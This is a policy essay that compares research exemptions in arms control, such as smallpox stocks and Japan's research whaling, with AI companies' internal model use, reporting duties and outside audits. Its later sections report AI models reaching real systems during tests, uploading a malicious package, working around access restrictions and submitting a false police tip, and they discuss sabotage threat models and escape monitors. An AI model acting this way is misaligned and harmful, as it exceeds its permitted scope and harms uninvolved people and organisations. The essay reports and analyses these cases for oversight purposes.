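| 2011 | The virus should still be destroyed, but members will discuss the date in 2014 |
| 2014 | No agreement on a date |
| 2024 | The laboratories may keep the virus, with another review by 2029 |

The 2002 decision mattered most because it removed the fixed date after which the virus would be destroyed unless the Assembly acted to keep it. The Assembly then had to agree on a new date before anyone would destroy the virus, so disagreement favoured the United States and Russia. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) describes the reviews ordered in 2007 and 2011, which repeated the debate without restoring a deadline.

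The two countries argue that scientists need live virus to test drugs, vaccines and diagnostics, and that someone else may have kept a secret stock. The research has produced useful results. American regulators approved tecovirimat, the first drug specifically for smallpox, in 2018, and a second drug in 2021. WHO outlined a programme for 2020–2023 that included decoding the genomes of dozens of samples and developing better diagnostic tests.

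Supporters of destruction reply that the most important work is finished, that scientists can do much of the rest with related viruses, and that an accident could bring smallpox back. The last person known to have died of the disease, Janet Parker, caught it in 1978 in a Birmingham building that housed a research laboratory. Dawn described a "stormy" WHO debate in which the United States and Russia opposed countries that wanted the virus destroyed.

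Their case is strong for any project that no longer needs live virus, but weaker for testing a new drug against smallpox itself, because there are no patients to test it on and a related virus may respond differently. The committee now advises by consensus that the laboratories should keep the virus, but its reasons have broadened. The research mandate concerns the return of smallpox, while the 2024 decision also cites mpox, a related disease that has caused large outbreaks since 2022. Mpox is a real threat, but it gives the laboratories a reason to continue after the smallpox work ends.

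In July 2014 staff found six forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s in a storage room on the NIH campus in Maryland. The virus in two of them could still grow. No one seems to have hidden the vials, but the United States had been assuring other countries for decades that its only stock was in Atlanta. The discovery supported the case for keeping the official stocks, since destroying them might not eliminate the virus, and also the case for destroying them, since laboratories lose track of dangerous samples.

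DNA synthesis has changed the debate more. In 2017 Canadian scientists announced they had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA fragments at a cost of about $100,000. The genome of smallpox virus is public, so a skilled team could probably make that virus too. In 2021 WHO reported that the committee had observed that scientists in one country built the COVID-19 virus from its genome before the first reported case of the disease, and had mentioned this as a benefit for developing countermeasures.

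Because scientists could recreate smallpox through synthesis, destroying the stocks would no longer guarantee that the virus was gone for good. But synthesis also weakens the case for keeping the stocks, since scientists could make the virus if they urgently needed it. Destroying the stocks would still remove the risk of an escape or theft from Atlanta or Novosibirsk.

### Japan's research whaling

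The 1946 whaling convention set up the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which has banned commercial whaling since 1986. The convention's Article VIII lets a government issue its own permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research" and set whatever limits on numbers it thinks fit. The article also requires permit holders to process the whales as far as practicable, so selling the meat is legal. The commission's scientists can comment on a permit but cannot refuse it.

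Japan began research whaling in the Antarctic in 1987, one season after the ban began. In 2005 it started a second programme there, JARPA II, under which it planned to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. The planned minke catch was roughly double that of the first programme, and Japan started JARPA II before the commission had finished reviewing the earlier results.

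Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice over its whaling in 2010. Japan argued that Article VIII of the whaling convention gave the government issuing the permit wide discretion. The Court ruled on 31 March 2014 that whether whaling is for scientific research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". It asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. The judges considered the decision to use lethal methods, how many whales Japan planned to kill and how it chose that number, the gap between planned and actual catches, the timetable, the published results and cooperation with other researchers.

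The Court decided by 12 votes to 4 that the JARPA II permits were not "for purposes of" scientific research, though it accepted that the programme involved such research in a broad sense. The actual catches were important evidence. Japan killed 853 minke whales in the first season but only 103 in 2012–13. It killed 18 fin whales over the first seven seasons and never killed a humpback. One of the programme's main aims was to study competition between whale species, which was difficult with so little data on two of the three species.

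Japan blamed some of the shortfall on protesters who obstructed its ships. That was a fair explanation, but Japan also maintained that the smaller catches could still give meaningful results. The judges reasoned that this claim cast doubt on whether it had ever needed 850 whales. They also found no evidence that Japan had properly studied whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing.

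By the time of the case, JARPA II had killed about 3,600 minke whales, but Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers from it. These used data from nine whales and did not address the programme's objectives. Japan had also submitted papers to the commission's scientists, but most were reports on the voyages. The Court gave weight to the short list of peer-reviewed papers because the programme's first six-year phase had ended. Otherwise the list would have been weaker evidence, because some research takes years to publish.

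This test is useful because it doesn't require proof of motive. Many critics believed that Japan wanted to preserve its whaling industry, but the Court did not have to decide whether they were right. Officials could have mixed motives as long as the research objectives alone justified the scale of the killing. In the disputes over American biodefence projects, checking whether a project's size and design matched its stated purpose would have been easier than establishing what officials intended.

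Some of the dissenting judges thought the majority should have given more weight to Japan's good faith. They had a point, because Article VIII lets the government set the number of whales killed, and judges are not experts in whale biology. But the majority only asked Japan to explain the numbers it had chosen, and found the explanation inadequate. It did not choose a better sample size or decide which scientific theory was right.

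### A smaller programme, then departure

The Court ordered Japan to revoke its permits for JARPA II and issue no more. Japan complied and killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season. It then designed a new programme, NEWREP-A, with a target of 333 minke whales a year. An expert panel convened by the commission concluded in 2015 that the proposal did not show a need to kill whales, but Japan went ahead. It reached the target in each of the next four seasons.

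The new target was less than half the old one, but higher than the catch in any of the four seasons before the judgment. The Court had forced Japan to write a better justification, but had not necessarily reduced the number of whales killed. In October 2015 Japan also stopped automatically letting the Court hear disputes about living marine resources, which made a second lawsuit much harder to bring.

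In September 2018 the International Whaling Commission rejected Japan's proposal to allow some commercial whaling again. Japan announced in December that it would leave, and did so on 30 June 2019. The next day it resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, and it ended its Antarctic hunt. Its first commercial quota, for the second half of 2019, was 227 whales, while its research programmes in the Antarctic and North Pacific had been killing more than 600 a year. Leaving meant that Japan no longer had to describe its whaling as research, but it also led Japan to kill fewer whales, at least at first.

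### Caps, approved sites, judges and exit

A cap is most useful when the worst harm requires a large amount. A tonne of nerve agent is too little to supply an army through a war, but more than enough for a terrorist attack or an assassination. The cap also lets inspectors object to a second tonne without discussing how much research the state wants to do.

Limiting material to approved sites works even for things that multiply, because inspectors can identify a violation by location without having to judge purpose. The vials that staff found in Maryland broke the rule whatever they were for, because the virus was not allowed there. The same rule could apply to a file of model weights on an unapproved server. But approving a site does not settle whether the work there should continue, and inspectors who visit only approved sites will not find copies kept elsewhere.

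Outside judges can assess that need, though they may do so late. Japan had been whaling for research in the Antarctic for 27 years and had killed around 10,000 minke whales there before the Court ruled. The smallpox committee reviews projects before they begin, which is much better for preventing harm, but it is less independent of the research than the Court was of whaling. A good arrangement would combine the committee's early review with the Court's independence and its practice of comparing the plan with the results.

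Countries' ability to leave an agreement limits what any of these checks can achieve. Japan left the whaling commission, and Finland left the Mine Ban Treaty while still holding its training mines. A member of the chemical weapons treaty can withdraw with 90 days' notice, though none has. The United States and Russia could keep their smallpox virus without leaving any agreement, because the World Health Assembly's decisions on destroying it are not legally binding.

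## By what routes do exemptions drift, and which of them appear in AI?

Countries sometimes escape the limits on an exemption by leaving the agreement, as Japan and Finland did, but more often the exemption loosens while everyone stays in. The cases of landmines, germs, nerve agents and whales suggest six routes, including exit. Each has an ordinary incentive behind it and doesn't require bad faith, and AI developers have some of the same incentives. In 2025 and 2026, self-classification in AI failed badly at least once, and secrecy limited what outsiders could check. The evidence of changed purposes in AI is ambiguous, and so far there is no evidence of idle stocks or postponed end dates, and only a loose parallel to exit.

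### Six routes and their incentives

Under self-classification, the people who want an exemption decide whether their own work qualifies, as EcoHealth and NIH did with the modified bat viruses. They usually understand the work better than anyone else, which is a good reason to ask them. But they lose time and money if they read the criteria strictly, and lose nothing by reading them leniently unless somebody checks.

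Stock kept without use is material held for a permitted purpose but hardly ever used, like Bangladesh's 12,050 mines. Storage is cheap, and an official may be blamed for destroying something the army later needs, while nobody gets into trouble for keeping it.

A new purpose can also appear under the old label, as when Project Coast, a programme that was supposed to protect troops, made poisons. Once the staff and equipment are in place, a second use takes few extra resources, and describing it as part of the first avoids having to ask for permission again.

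Secrecy blocks review when it keeps information from people who could object, as when the United States left Clear Vision out of its declarations. Governments and companies have secrets worth protecting, but they usually decide for themselves what counts as one, and they can withhold an awkward decision on the same grounds as a real vulnerability.

Keepers put off an end date by asking for more time whenever it approaches, as the United States and Russia did with smallpox virus. When the work stops, particular people immediately lose projects and perhaps jobs, while the benefit is an accident that never happens. Another few years will therefore nearly always seem reasonable.

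A country can also leave an agreement and keep the stock that an exemption allowed it to hold, as Finland apparently did with its training mines. A government that is unsure it will always want to follow the rule has a reason to keep more than it currently needs, and little reason to disclose that it is doing so.

### Contractors who counted as internal

Unfiltered access extended beyond the few contractors who had Claude Mythos Preview without its biology filters. From May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with such filters, until April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms that Anthropic uses to collect human feedback on its models, The Next Web reported. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

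This is the clearest AI example of a misapplied exemption. Anthropic's own staff may well need unfiltered models for testing, but the contractors were a far larger group, and outside vendors had vetted them. Many vendors lacked screening that could stop even the lower tier of attacker Anthropic plans for. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the model, which gave them much more scope than rating a fixed set of answers would have.

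It was probably a mistake, and Anthropic disclosed it. The setting also seems to have been wrong from the start, so this was not an exemption that gradually widened. But the mistake lasted eleven months, and nobody outside the company could have noticed it. With logging off, it was presumably also harder to find out afterwards whether anyone had misused the access.

A developer can also classify its own model strictly even when that disrupts its work, as OpenAI did with Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might have "critical" cyber capabilities under the company's own safety framework. It immediately restricted the model to more secure research environments instead of waiting for better evidence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work the company analysed fell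 by 59.2% in the following week.

That same week, however, computing power for other classes of model rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of what Astra had lost. OpenAI expects this to happen whenever a new control takes effect, because computing power is valuable and researchers will find another use for it. Moving work to a less dangerous model is fine, but if a restriction applies only to a named class of model and the next class is nearly as capable, much of the dangerous work can continue on that next class.

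Developers who classify their own work as exempt under the EU's AI Act don't have to report it, so outsiders can't count them or check whether they are right.

### Using unreleased models for AI research

AI companies now use their own models to help build the next ones, so internal use is an obvious place to look for changed purposes. OpenAI's second report titled *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November and subtitled *The jagged frontier*, measures how much coding agents (AI systems that write and run software with little supervision) speed up the company's research. The agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They had a 79% success rate at monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks involved in running finished models. Some researchers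 used up to $23,000 worth of agents' work in a day.

These figures don't show whether the agents ran on unreleased models, and the September report doesn't name the models behind them. The report prices the agents' work at customer rates and links the growth in experiments to the adoption of Codex, OpenAI's commercial coding tool, so much of the use was probably of products already on sale. That is only a guess, because a company can price an unreleased model at the rate for a similar released one.

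By mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 worth of agents' work a day, and the research organisation used 3.1 working days of agents' time for every working day of human labour. People still set the priorities, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

Anthropic's internal-only Model 2 is firmer evidence that companies use unreleased models in their work, but it is weak evidence of drift. Anthropic does not claim to keep Model 2 to study its dangers, and no rule prevented its staff from using it for ordinary work. OpenAI is equally open about its aim of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Commercial use of a model that no rule restricted may be worrying for other reasons, but it is not abuse of an exemption.

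To show that a model's purpose had changed, a critic would need evidence that the company had said it was keeping the model for tests, and records of staff later using it for something else. There is no public case like this. That is only mildly reassuring, because the records would be on the company's own servers.

The word "research" may itself cause exemptions to drift later. When the EU's drafters excluded models used for research from the general-purpose rules, they probably had in mind models that researchers were still working on. Their wording could also cover a model that does research, and a company might call it a research model for as long as it kept producing useful ideas. As AI comes closer to doing most of a laboratory's work, the word will exclude fewer models.

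### An exemption from OpenAI's training pause

OpenAI came closer to granting a real research exemption in July 2026. On 20 July it temporarily shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This followed an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

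Some training experiments with Astra-class models still ran between 20 July and 6 August. OpenAI reports that most of them, measured by computing power, were meant to test its safety and security improvements. The exception is sensible because a company can't tell whether a repaired training system is safe without running something on it. OpenAI also published a rough measure of how much of the activity served the stated purpose, which the landmine treaty does not require its members to do.

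But "majority" could mean 51% or 95%, and OpenAI doesn't explain what the other runs were for. They may have been work that the pause never covered or that OpenAI had allowed to resume under stronger controls. A breakdown by purpose would settle this, and OpenAI presumably has one, since it would have needed one to tell that most of the runs were for safety.

### What companies feared from internal use

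Companies had already studied the risks of internal use, but they mostly asked a different question. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic argued that its summer 2025 models did not pose a significant risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic says sabotage was also the first threat in its February 2026 risk report. The concern is that a model that writes a laboratory's code could tamper with the laboratory's systems or with the training of later models.

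The 2025 analysis deliberately left out threats in which people intend harm. It also did not set out to examine whether managers might gradually start using a model for purposes they had not announced, which can happen without malice. A company could show convincingly that its internal model would never sabotage anything and still be using it for an undisclosed purpose.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was more worried about speed. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September he published an account of the new dangers from AI accelerating its own development, and called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. In a report the same week, OpenAI argued that the law should require companies to track publicly how close they are to AI that improves itself. This requirement would give outsiders their first regular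 information about internal use, although OpenAI would presumably want to leave out what it considers proprietary.

### Redactions that readers can see

Anthropic gives two grounds for redacting its risk reports. It removes text that would make misuse more likely, and text that would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit", as Anthropic wrote in one report. The first resembles the reason governments give for classifying biodefence work. The second is more concerning, because the company is weighing its own commercial interest against the public's.

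The arrangement is still much better than the American declarations on biodefence, whose readers could not tell that anything was missing. Anthropic's readers know that it has removed something. Its technical employees can generally read the full text, as can an internal team whose job is to challenge the report. Some outside reviewers will also see it, and Anthropic asks all the reviewers whether the redactions are appropriate. If a reviewer objected publicly, the company would have to explain itself.

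Secrecy has nevertheless limited what the public can check. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about how fast the company's research was accelerating. Outsiders therefore have to trust Anthropic's or METR's account of that evidence. The redactions don't establish an abuse, since publishing the evidence might really have helped competitors to speed up.

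### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, several AI tests affected people and organisations that were not involved in the testing. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its models, including Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributed this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet.

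The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access. As is standard, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

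Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents. The company found a fourth, from January, only because staff collecting transcripts in August for an outside review by METR came across a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. It covered about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

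False instructions only partly explain the models' behaviour. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. But the models kept to their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to conceal what they had done. Anthropic considers offensive actions like these unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out an attack.

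The UK AI Security Institute reported a similar problem on 4 August. It had asked Mythos 5, again running without the usual safeguards, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In this case the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, which was its standard practice then but no longer is.

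The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, were milder, and Anthropic divided them into four categories:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
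- It used link-shortening services to get round limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. Anthropic found that the cases had minimal real-world impact, and it withheld the organisations' names, partly because they asked it to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Most of the behaviour was what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around the obstacle when it should stop.

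The Philadelphia police made one case public themselves. On 18 July, in a test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police website for tips from the public, and Claude filled in the form as if it might have information about a murder. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police pointed out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

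The police first heard about the tip from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days after it was submitted. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the authorities criticised the company for taking two months to tell them, though 81 days is closer to three. Some of that time may have passed before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip, but if the police had acted on it, they would not have considered that much of an excuse.

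Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This will prevent a repeat of the Philadelphia case but make some tests less realistic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

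### Accidents and drift

These incidents were accidents rather than drift, because the purpose of the cybersecurity tests stayed the same throughout. The separation between the tests and the outside world failed. Anyone deciding whether to let testers run models without safeguards should take the resulting harm into account, but it isn't evidence that the testers were using the permission for something else.

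The Philadelphia case has even less to do with research exemptions, because Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models and filling in a web form is not a dangerous capability. The British institute's case is slightly closer to drift, because open internet access had become routine in tests that were supposed to take place on a simulated network. But outsiders cannot tell whether the institute's earlier tests were more isolated, and so whether its practice had loosened.

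The incidents are better evidence about how long detection takes. Anthropic took about seven months to identify the January incident, even though it had the transcripts and was willing to publish what it found. A hacked website has an owner who may notice and complain, but if staff gradually began using a testing model for other work, there would be no victim to do so, and the change could easily take longer to detect.

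### The dropped commitment to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to stop training or releasing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It had made them in earlier versions of its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Its main argument was that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, which could leave the world less safe. It also argued that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone.

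The argument about competitors is reasonable and would apply to any safety-minded company in a race. But it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the commitment and competition was already obvious. A promise to stop is only worth much if it holds when stopping is hard. The policy still provides for public risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. These give outsiders more information than they used to have, but publishing them doesn't halt development.

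The commitment was a restriction, and Anthropic loosened it openly, with a date and an explanation, so this was not drift in a research exemption. There is also no public evidence that a pause was due when the company made the change. The change does affect exemptions indirectly. If a developer must stop work on a model when safeguards are inadequate, it needs an exception to keep studying that model. Without that duty, it can continue without ever saying what the study is for.

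The closest historical parallel is the 2002 smallpox decision, which removed the date on which the virus stocks would have been destroyed by default. Anthropic's old policy also had a default, which was to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Now someone at the company has to decide that a pause is worth the drawbacks, while competitors are probably not pausing.

### Routes without AI evidence

No AI developer appears to have postponed the end date of a research exemption, mainly because hardly any exemptions have one. This is worse than the position of the smallpox laboratories, whose 1999 deadline at least forced governments to argue in public about whether the virus was still needed.

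There is no evidence of idle stock either, and such evidence would be hard to find because developers do not appear to publish lists of the helpful-only models and model organisms they hold, or how often anyone uses them. Some of these models are probably sitting unused, because a file costs little to store and somebody may want to repeat an old test. Anthropic has promised to preserve its retired models, which would create a large archive, but keeping them is consistent with the reasons it announced.

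Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment resembles exit in one respect, since it kept its models and gave up a rule that might have stopped work on them. But Finland left a treaty whose other members could at least protest, while Anthropic was the only party to its own promise. A closer parallel would be a developer that ended its voluntary testing agreement with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation after a bad result and kept using the model. No developer has publicly done that.

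## What reporting constrains a retained model?

Developers do not have to list the dangerous models they keep, so outsiders cannot tell an idle model from one that staff use every day. A duty to report would help only if keepers had to state both what they hold and what people did with it during the period. A keeper that reports only its stock can send the same number every year, as Bangladesh does with its landmines. Someone who does not work for the keeper has to check each report. There must also be a penalty for false or missing reports, or a keeper with something to hide will not report. The biological weapons treaty has no such penalty, and many of its members send no yearly declaration.

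### What to count when copies are free

A count of model files is much less informative than a count of landmines, because copying a file takes almost no effort and testing does not use it up. Other figures would be more useful.

A developer could list every place that holds the weights, with a fingerprint of the file (a short code calculated from its contents). An inspector could recalculate the fingerprint on the server to confirm that the file is the declared one. A copy anywhere else would be a violation. But changing even one number in the file changes the fingerprint, so a search for the declared fingerprint would miss an altered copy.

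The developer could also report how many people can use the model without its safeguards and, separately, how many can copy or change the weights. Counting accounts early on would have revealed that Anthropic's contractors had unfiltered access, while counting job titles might not have.

The computing time spent on each purpose is the nearest equivalent to the number of mines a state uses in training. Companies have at least some of this information, since OpenAI could work out how far the computing power for its Astra-class models fell in a single week. Staff would label the purpose of each job and might describe it too favourably, but an auditor could pick fifty jobs at random and check what each one did. This figure is good for detecting a gradual change in how a company uses a model but poor for detecting a single misuse, because one question about a pathogen takes almost no computing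 time.

Finally, the developer could record who made each altered version, why, and whether it still exists. Without this record, a list of dangerous models can be out of date within days, because staff can remove the refusals from an ordinary model with a little extra training.

Suppose the company with the unreleased biology model had to report these figures for its two years of use. The numbers below are invented.

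| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the weights | 2, in one data centre | 3, in two data centres |
| People with access | 40 | 40 |
| Chip-hours spent measuring the model itself | 12,000 (60%) | 3,000 (5%) |
| Chip-hours spent testing other products | 8,000 (40%) | 57,000 (95%) |
| Altered versions in existence | 1 | 4 |

The number of people has not changed, and the company still describes all of the work as evaluation. But the chip-hours show that the company now uses the model mainly to improve its products. The company may have a good reason for this, but it would have to give that reason, and a regulator could ask whether a research exemption still applied.

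### What developers report today

California's SB 53 contains the clearest legal duty to report on models that stay inside a company. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do so every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that they choose, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that before a company uses a model extensively in-house, it must explain in its published safety framework why its precautions are adequate. The framework must also address the risk that a model will get round the company's oversight.

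The summaries concern risk, so a developer could comply without stating how many helpful-only versions it has or what its staff do with them. The public will not see the summaries either, because the statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, lets developers submit them confidentially.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, or sooner if someone is in imminent danger, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). But another firm, Goodwin (2025), explains that unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft or alteration, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or similar harm. This leaves a large gap for retained models, because a developer would not have to report the theft of an internal model's weights under this rule unless it led to such harm.

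The state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a missing report or a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Most of the older arrangements don't cover both, but the amount is small for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model.

In the EU, developers that have signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI send the European Commission's AI Office a "model report" before they place one of the most capable models on the market. The report sets out the risks they found, their safeguards and their reasons for going ahead. They must also send one for a model they use only internally if that use counts as placing it on the market, but whether it does is unsettled.

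| Report | Recipient | Content | Frequency | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 internal-use summary | California's Office of Emergency Services | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | No |
| SB 53 incident report | California's Office of Emergency Services | Date, short description, why it qualifies, and any link to internal use | Within 15 days of discovery | Anonymised yearly totals from 2027 |
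| EU model report | AI Office | Risks, safeguards and reasons for going ahead | Before a model goes on the market, then updates | A summary at most |
| Anthropic's risk report | Anyone, with a fuller version for reviewers | The company's assessment of its own models' risks | Every three to six months | Yes, with redactions |

None of these reports requires a list of the versions a developer keeps or a breakdown of their use.

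The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed in September 2026, may add outside checks. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. It is unclear whether the auditors will have to publish anything. If the standards required an inventory of restricted models, the auditors would have a specific record to check.

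### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best test so far of an outside check is METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which METR published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

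This was much more than testers usually get, but according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. When it included other developers' models in the calculation, its estimate of the speedup fell to 1.4 times.

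Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its redactions covered most of the key evidence, and it said they were meant to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

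The redactions matter because outsiders disagree about what the data mean. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once one counts the extra computing power a company would give to more productive researchers. One version of this argument treats progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling labour alone then multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.5, while doubling both inputs doubles it. AI's share therefore depends partly on how fast research computing grew, which Anthropic knows and could publish.

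Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on it, and Anthropic was able to withdraw it even though the auditor was already working in its offices. A similar breakdown of computing power would be the most useful figure for judging a retained model.

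### What METR found in the risk reports

METR had more success when it compared Anthropic's public statements with private ones. In August, Anthropic stated in its public risk report that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in a fuller version that METR read in private. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

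The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it misled readers about how close the company was to its own warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which nobody with only the public version could have established.

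Anthropic was already revising its position when METR published. Cotra (2026) noted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that earlier that week the company had told investors it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's findings may have hastened the change, but the legal risk of misleading investors could also explain it.

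METR had caught a plainer error in Anthropic's February risk report. In summarising a staff survey about how far its model could automate research, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show it. Only someone with access to the underlying records can find a small mistake of this kind.

Some critics consider METR too close to the companies to be an effective check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. During the autumn assessment, one team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that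 conflict reviewed the person's work. METR's published criticism is reasonable evidence that these ties have not silenced it. The objection about its lack of authority is harder to answer, as the dropped check shows.

By mid-October, while the assessment was still under way, six METR employees had company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic kept the right to require redactions.

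### The conditions on OpenAI's assessors

In November OpenAI announced similar arrangements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company presented them as meeting its commitments under the Accord, but that they fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Other safety researchers made the same complaint to NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

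One of the assessors, the non-profit laboratory Transluce, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. From early December, its staff have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions. Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about internal-only models, so the public will learn nothing from this assessment about the models that are hardest to observe otherwise. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings, but its members, who have power over the company, are not outsiders.

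The other published agreement shows why assessors need the right to describe the limits on their work. Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the conditions of its work publicly as essential. By 4 December, Apollo had used that right to say that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that this might leave it unable to determine whether the models can act against users, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

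Both projects examine how models behave, but neither sets out to check whether employees use an internal model for the purpose the company gave, which is what someone policing a research exemption would most want to know. An assessor with access to usage records could examine how models behave and check how employees use them.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

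The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

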